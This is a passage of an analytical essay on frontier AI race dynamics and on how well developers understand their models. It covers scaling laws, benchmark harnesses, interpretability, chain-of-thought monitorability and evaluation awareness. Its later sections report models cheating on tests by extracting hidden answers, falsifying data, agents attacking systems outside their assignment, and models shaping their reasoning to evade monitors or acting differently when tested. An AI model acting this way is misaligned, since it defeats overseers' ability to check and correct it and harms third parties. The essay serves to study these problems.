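These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in the model into months between OpenAI and Anthropic. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower could close the gap by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. The model is more useful for working out which changes make a race safer.

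### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows them, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster, with enmity of 1, of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. With enmity of 0.5, the figures are 42 and 67 per cent. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and they are less likely to win against many others.

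In two recent economic models, AI developers put more effort into speed when they have more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger from a given pace of research stays the same. Merging companies would therefore reduce the risk in these models, though it would also concentrate power.

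Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information can increase the danger. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team that knows nothing has to allow for the chance that it would have won without the cut. In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any capabilities, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

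### What later models change

The original model is a simplification in which teams choose once, only first place counts, and nobody can sue the winner or refuse to buy its product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also questions whether AI development has a finishing line. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the first company's mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut back on safety to get there.

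#### Safety that helps performance

Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, but the score *c* − *s* assumes that every precaution slows development. Suppose complete safety reduced speed by only half as much as in the original model, so that the score was *c* − 0.5*s*. The same derivation would give the leader a safety level of Δ/(0.5*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.8 instead of 0.4. If safety reduced speed by only a quarter as much, the leader could choose complete safety.

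*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Developers remain safe even when they are closely matched, as long as safety reduces performance only slightly. If it reduces performance a lot, helping the weaker developer catch up encourages both to cut corners on safety. The second case is more likely, according to the paper.

#### Customers and liability

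Developers that neglect safety can lose customers who notice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market in which customers may find out that a developer has ignored precautions and then refuse its product. Suppose two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and one becomes 50 per cent faster by skipping precautions. Its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Leaving aside the money saved, skipping precautions benefits the developer only if the chance of discovery is below one in six.

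Business customers can also improve safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally leads such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy studies ordinary errors rather than catastrophes, and mainly considers a single supplier, so the result is weak evidence about a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

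Customers are also poor judges of AI safety, much as airline passengers are of aviation software. Askell and colleagues argue that this is why other industries need regulation and liability. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early but generally do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and buyers make them bear more of the cost of a dangerous drug. AI companies bear less of the cost of their failures, because many victims would not be customers and because regulators find the risks hard to measure.

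Liability could make up some of the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be too poor, in the usual sense, to pay damages. It identifies causation as a greater concern, because a court might be unable to tell which developer was responsible for harm caused by many interacting AI systems. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, and its results also depend heavily on enforcement. In the model, strong penalties favour safe development, while weak ones allow unsafe developers to survive or even dominate.

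Partial liability does not remove the incentive to release first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a possibly unsafe system now and testing it for another period. A large first-mover advantage can make both release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But if private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release and reveal the risks. Competition can then lead to fewer early releases than would be best for the two firms jointly.

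#### A disaster that would harm everyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a disaster that would ruin every developer would not be enough to make them slow down. If a rival is going to release a dangerous system anyway, a developer that waits still suffers the disaster and also gives up its chance of winning. The harm from the disaster is the same whether or not the developer waits, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan therefore recommends penalties that fall on the developer responsible, or an agreement to share the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such an agreement with the Armstrong model, in which sharing the gains would work much like reducing enmity.

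The argument depends on the rival going ahead whatever the developer does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research stops until either the research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what the firms expect of each other.

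In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowledge of capabilities usually increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to cheating. Real developers compete repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether more openness would help.

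Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the race. OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face are some evidence against this, though the pauses were short and OpenAI remained among the leaders.

Gan tries to separate the risk added by the contest for first place from the risk added because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. In a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the risk that racing adds beyond what the laboratories would choose jointly. When the chance is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 44 per cent. Gan holds safety spending fixed and studies how much computing power goes to capability research, so these figures concern reckless speed rather than reduced testing. The scenarios are illustrative, and the split depends on the method of calculation.

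### People in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a participant could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the participant's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

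The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people chose between the 90 per cent and 60 per cent groups, though they had predicted safer choices in the 90 per cent group. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest analyses. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

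This resembles a race to the bottom, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The effect of race position was weaker than the paper's title suggests, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants risked only their own winnings, while a developer that cuts safety endangers other people and answers to colleagues, lawyers and regulators.

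### Testing time

The best-known evidence that developers have cut safety effort concerns testing time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources said testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one source said some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released later that month, had less than a week. The evaluation group METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

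OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible for tests made up of many standard questions, which a computer can run overnight. Automation helps less when a tester has to notice something odd, think of an explanation and try again. If it took two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities, a tester with one week would probably have missed them.

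Still, the report covers one company and relies largely on unnamed people. There was also more uncertainty about what GPT-4 could do than about most later releases. Developers do not routinely publish how many days outsiders had to test each model, so nobody can yet show whether testing time has fallen across the industry. More recently, OpenAI has begun to write safety cases before large training runs as well as before release, which suggests that safety effort has increased in some respects.

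In the same month, OpenAI explicitly linked its safeguards to those of its rivals. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, the clause permits the behavior the race model predicts, in which one developer reduces its precautions because another has reduced its own.

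### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

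This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. In their model, a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and a company with almost no lead can take almost no precautions without falling behind. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies to cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that holds back when others do not, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. The old pledge exposed Anthropic to the losses described in the third condition, since it would have had to stop whatever its competitors did.

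Kaplan thought a pause by Anthropic alone would have no benefit, which could be true even for a company that cared only about safety and not about earning more. Gan's results partly support him. When one laboratory in the model slows to the pace that all of them would choose together, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety gain from a common rule. If Gan is right, then, Kaplan's claim that a pause "wouldn't actually help anyone" is too strong. Every developer can also give Kaplan's reason, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

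Under the new policy, Anthropic now also publishes plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders more to criticise. It also postponed its next large training run in November 2026, though no pledge required it to. But in February it had given up a promise made in advance, which rivals and the public could have held it to when a pause was most expensive.

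### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". His main example of a race to the top is hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its practices, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

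This mechanism could be powerful, because few people can do this research and companies compete fiercely to hire them. It works best for practices that a recruit can see and cares about. Amodei adds that it works better for a company in the lead, which has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by being there. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does good.

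Some public cases fit his account. A few months after Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. In September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

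Neither case shows that competition alone was responsible. The British government had asked companies for their safety policies before a summit in 2023, and companies made the Seoul promises to governments. The pledge on evaluators came after the attack on Hugging Face, when every developer needed to reassure the public. Copying a safety policy is also easier than following it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work over the long term.

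Developers can also work together to raise standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It notes that OpenAI expresses concern in its Charter about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

### Telling the two accounts apart

Much of the evidence is consistent both with competition lowering safety effort and with it not doing so. A fast-growing company can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its budget falls. Two developers may add the same safeguard in the same month because one copied the other, or because their models reached the same dangerous ability at the same time. Tests may be shorter because developers are rushing or because testing has become more efficient, and telling which requires knowing what the tests missed.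 If people regularly found dangerous abilities soon after release, and longer tests would have caught them, efficiency would be a poor explanation.

The most useful cases involve precautions that slow a developer down and that no law requires. If competition lowers safety effort, developers should weaken such precautions when a rival gets close and restore them when they have a comfortable lead. Figures for testing time, compared with the gap between the leading models, would show whether they do. If competition raises safety effort, rivals should adopt such a precaution after one company introduces it, and keep it when they fall behind. A survey of researchers who turned down job offers would also help, because it could test Amodei's explanation without relying on Anthropic's account of its own recruits.

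Competition seems to spread some safety practices and weaken others. Developers have copied safety frameworks and promises of outside scrutiny, which are visible and slow development fairly little. Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the promise to stop development, dropped that promise, which could have slowed its work a great deal. These cases are consistent with the slowdown from a precaution mattering as much as the models suggest, but a handful of cases from a few companies cannot establish that.

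Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for research will be a better test than most of whether competition lowers safety effort, because the wait delays its work a little and no law requires it. If OpenAI or Google adopted the wait without an incident or an order prompting them, that would support Amodei's view. If Anthropic shortened it once a rival moved ahead, that would be further evidence of a race to the bottom.

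## What is and is not understood about existing systems

A shortened test matters more when the developer knows little else about its model. Engineers who cut short the trials of a new bridge can still use its drawings to calculate the load it will bear. AI developers have much less information of this kind, which is what Pachocki means when he calls AI "grown more than designed". He compares studying AI to neuroscience, in which researchers keep finding small mechanisms but cannot fully explain what the whole system does.

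Describing models as "grown, not made" can make them sound more mysterious than they are. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that they are also products of human research, engineering and design. Developers know the exact layout of the network and can read every number in it. They can run the same input twice, change one number and see what difference it makes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they cannot reliably predict from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation.

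How serious the gaps in understanding are depends on what researchers want to know. They might want to predict what a larger model will do, measure what a finished model can do, learn how it produces its answers, or identify its goals.

### Predicting what a larger model will do

Developers can predict the average prediction loss of a larger model quite accurately before they train it. The loss falls smoothly as they add parameters, data and compute, and researchers call the curve a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

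L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the floor set by the unpredictability of the text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data should therefore have a loss of

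1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token.

Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would take about 100 times the compute. The formula then gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor of 1.69. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the data in 2024 and got different constants, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the smooth decline has held up well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

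A good forecast of the loss is little help in predicting particular abilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats in a smaller model to zero in a larger one. The larger model has learned to do the arithmetic perfectly, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0005 nats. Nobody would notice that change if the average also fell by 0.13 nats for other reasons.

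OpenAI had mixed results when it tried to predict GPT-4's abilities directly. It forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But among earlier models, larger ones had been worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

#### The dispute over emergent abilities

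*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, researchers can't use tests on small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from the scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time gives a perfect answer about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). At 90 per cent per token the figure is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. The score can therefore rise sharply while accuracy per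 token improves steadily. If researchers gave partial credit, they would see the improvement earlier.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes performed about equally at the same loss. Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers could sometimes predict an ability by giving smaller models extra training on the task. Their method worked only for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the smaller ones.

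Developers can often foresee improvement on a task they already measure if they have models close to the point where improvement begins. These forecasts do not cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. The scaling laws above describe pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

A 2026 forecast of how well AI models would perform tasks without writing out any reasoning proved too low within months. Researchers had estimated the models' time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. With data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that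 September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks.

### Measuring what a finished model can do

Developers can give a finished model any test they like, but the results depend heavily on how they run the test.

#### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the hardest version of a well-known test. This version consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task).

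ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses a Standard harness in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Astra did better with this help at every setting, and at lower cost:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
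|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness with maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it scored worse with a little reasoning than with none, contrary to the usual rule that more reasoning helps.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The other harness is closer to what a customer would get from the product. For safety, the higher score probably matters more, since a developer needs to know what its model can do when somebody sets it up well.

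Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. Sol's score also understated what it could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI turned on the two settings.

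Even an accurate score shows performance only on what the test contains. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, the result surprised the people who built the test, who had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game, because it would have to explore more. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96 per cent of levels.

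#### When a model cheats on the test

Scores can also be too high. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks, and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts, and its estimate changed enormously with the decision:

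| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the few long tasks that remained provided little evidence. None of the three ways of handling the cheating shows how well Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat.

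METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in capability. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

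Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR also has limited staff, so it measures some models late and others not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

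These tests can still show large differences between models. No reasonable choice of method would put GPT-4 level with Astra. The tests work much less well when a developer has to decide whether a new model falls just above or just below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires further safeguards.

### Seeing how a model produces its answers

A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list. Researchers can easily read these numbers, but a single one rarely stands for anything in particular, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many numbers.

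The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that involve some concept and texts that do not, and train a small program to tell the two sets apart. Probes take little compute, but they detect only the concepts researchers chose to look for. They may also pick up information that does not affect the model's answer.

In dictionary learning, researchers train a second network to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a list of perhaps millions. They do not have to choose the concepts beforehand. To find out what a feature represents, they look at the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers turned the feature up, Claude brought the bridge into answers about unrelated subjects, which is good evidence that the feature affected the output.

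Researchers can trace a circuit, a chain of features that leads from the question to the answer. In 2025 Anthropic asked one of its models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

#### How much these methods explain

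Researchers have only partial measures of how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short, and a diagram could take a person hours to understand. In 2024, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of learned features, then ran the rest of the model as usual. Performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the dictionary had missed a good deal of the information GPT-4 was using.

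These figures are old for the field and come from favourable conditions. An agent working for several hours produces far more activity than a model answering a question about Dallas, and no comparable figure exists for the agent's work.

#### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method aims to find one useful part of a model's activity rather than describe all of it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a tool that lists the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on two other Claude models.

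The tool, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activations *h* in one layer would affect the activations in the last layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. For each layer the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

To read a layer, researchers multiply its activations by J and apply the step that normally turns the last layer into words, which produces a ranked list of words. They average J over many contexts because the effect in any one sentence depends on that sentence. The average reflects the model's general readiness to mention something.

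In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The copied text contained no sign of the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and then "seven", as we would expect if the model squared three and then subtracted two.

The researchers also tested whether these representations cause the answer. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the representation of soccer for that of rugby, the model named rugby instead. Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then split each concept's representation into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials,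 compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

The lens seems useful for safety checks. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick" while the model's visible behaviour seemed normal. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a smaller Claude model further to make it report more honestly on its own work. Its score for dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they suppressed the representations of ethical words that the training had added. Those representations accounted for about five sixths of the improvement, which is an unusually clear explanation of a change in behaviour. They accounted for less of it on a second test of deception.

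But the readable part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, and Anthropic notes that it has no role in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "user", "trick" and "refuse" could mean that the model plans to trick the user or that it has noticed a trick and will refuse. In the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and some lists from later layers make no sense either.

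A habit that training has made automatic might also bypass this activity, as grammar does. For that reason, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching it would be enough to catch a misaligned model. The company that built the models also did the research, so outside checks are important. *J-Space*, an explainer published by Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but it does not repeat the whole study.

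#### Amodei's target

In his April 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reaching a point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

By December 2026, researchers had made real progress towards Anthropic's goal of detecting "most model problems", but had not reached it. They can find some faults that they planted themselves, and they can read some thoughts that a model does not express. Detecting most problems is a much stronger claim, and testing it would require knowing how many problems a model has, including those that nobody has found. If the goal allows until the end of 2027, Anthropic has about a year left. No published work comes close to showing that its tools would detect most faults in an ordinary frontier model.

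### Finding out what a model is trying to do

Developers cannot rely on asking a model about its intentions, because its account of itself may be wrong even when it has no reason to deceive. In the 2025 research on circuits, Anthropic's model added 36 and 59 along two paths in parallel, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

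The chain of thought is more informative, because a model needs it for difficult work. A model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so when a problem takes more, it has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. Long plans therefore tend to leave a written trace, and OpenAI's rule against training on the reasoning itself is meant to keep that trace accurate.

#### How training weakens the evidence

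In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment in which they penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model largely stopped writing about cheating but most of the cheating continued, so its reasoning was no longer good evidence of whether it was cheating.

The chain of thought can also become less useful even when nobody trains on it directly, and Pachocki gives several reasons why this is happening. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other agents. Developers have to supervise those messages, so some of the pressure may carry over to the reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what they write while they reason, and they can do more without writing anything.

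OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform a task, then asked a second model a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI gave Astra a hint and asked the second model whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both.

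When the second model saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra often wrote less, and sometimes nothing, so there was less to judge. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, though on some tasks Astra still gave an innocent-looking explanation for an answer that the hint had influenced. The second model did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the actions, but generally did worse when it saw both, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice.

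Another test measured how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. This ability is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to evade a monitor. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

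OpenAI offers two reassurances. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra also does not seem able to hide a long line of reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk should be mostly limited to what it can do without writing out its reasoning. This limit helps, but it is less comforting than it would have been a year earlier, because a model that can do half an hour's work without written reasoning can do quite a lot.

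The company does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning rose so much, or whether it can reverse the change. It is fairly confident that it did not train on the reasoning to any significant degree, and quite confident that the model's new architecture was not responsible.

Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it out as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety researchers worried about this architecture, though less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

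#### Models that recognise a test

A developer could ignore the model's reasoning and watch what it does in a range of difficult situations. This works only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being watched, which is hard to assume because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether models recognise when they are being tested. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also showed that believing they were being tested made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the good behaviour in such tests is a response to being tested.

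Newer models mention tests more often in their reasoning. In Apollo's three-day examination of Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned tests in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting was 27.7 per cent. The rates for these two models can fairly be compared with each other, but not directly with those from 2025, because the situations were different.

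Apollo found very little misbehaviour in Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often detected that it was being tested and the testers had little time.

Models show awareness of being tested less often when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its own staff had given to AI, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. Astra is the newer model, and its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work.

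All these rates reflect only what models write down. With the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's internal activity during safety tests. When they suppressed these, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had not shown before. Interpretability could become a good way to check for hidden awareness, but researchers would first have to establish how often it misses such awareness.

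#### Better behaved, or harder to catch

OpenAI describes Astra as its best-aligned model, and some evidence supports this. In the simulated programming tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra and 73 by Sol. The reduction was slightly larger when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. The attack on Hugging Face also prompted OpenAI to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

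The UK AI Security Institute got a less encouraging result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet. So Astra usually obeyed a clear rule, but did not reliably infer one from the purpose of the task. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether Astra would have held back in a real one.

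Recorded misconduct can fall because a model behaves better or because its misconduct is harder to detect. Better behavior probably explains much of Astra's improvement, since many of the serious cases involved visible acts, such as using a password without permission, and Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's. The evidence is weaker for subtler misconduct. Deliberately poor work, for example, may look exactly like honest mistakes, and only the model's reasoning would show that it was intentional.

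METR had anticipated this difficulty in its report on Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were obvious, because a developer that catches clumsy cheating would probably catch worse things too. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them just by testing the finished model before release. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

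OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is working on monitors that read activations directly and training models to confess to misconduct. It has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it has not published the limit.

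## What limited understanding implies for larger systems

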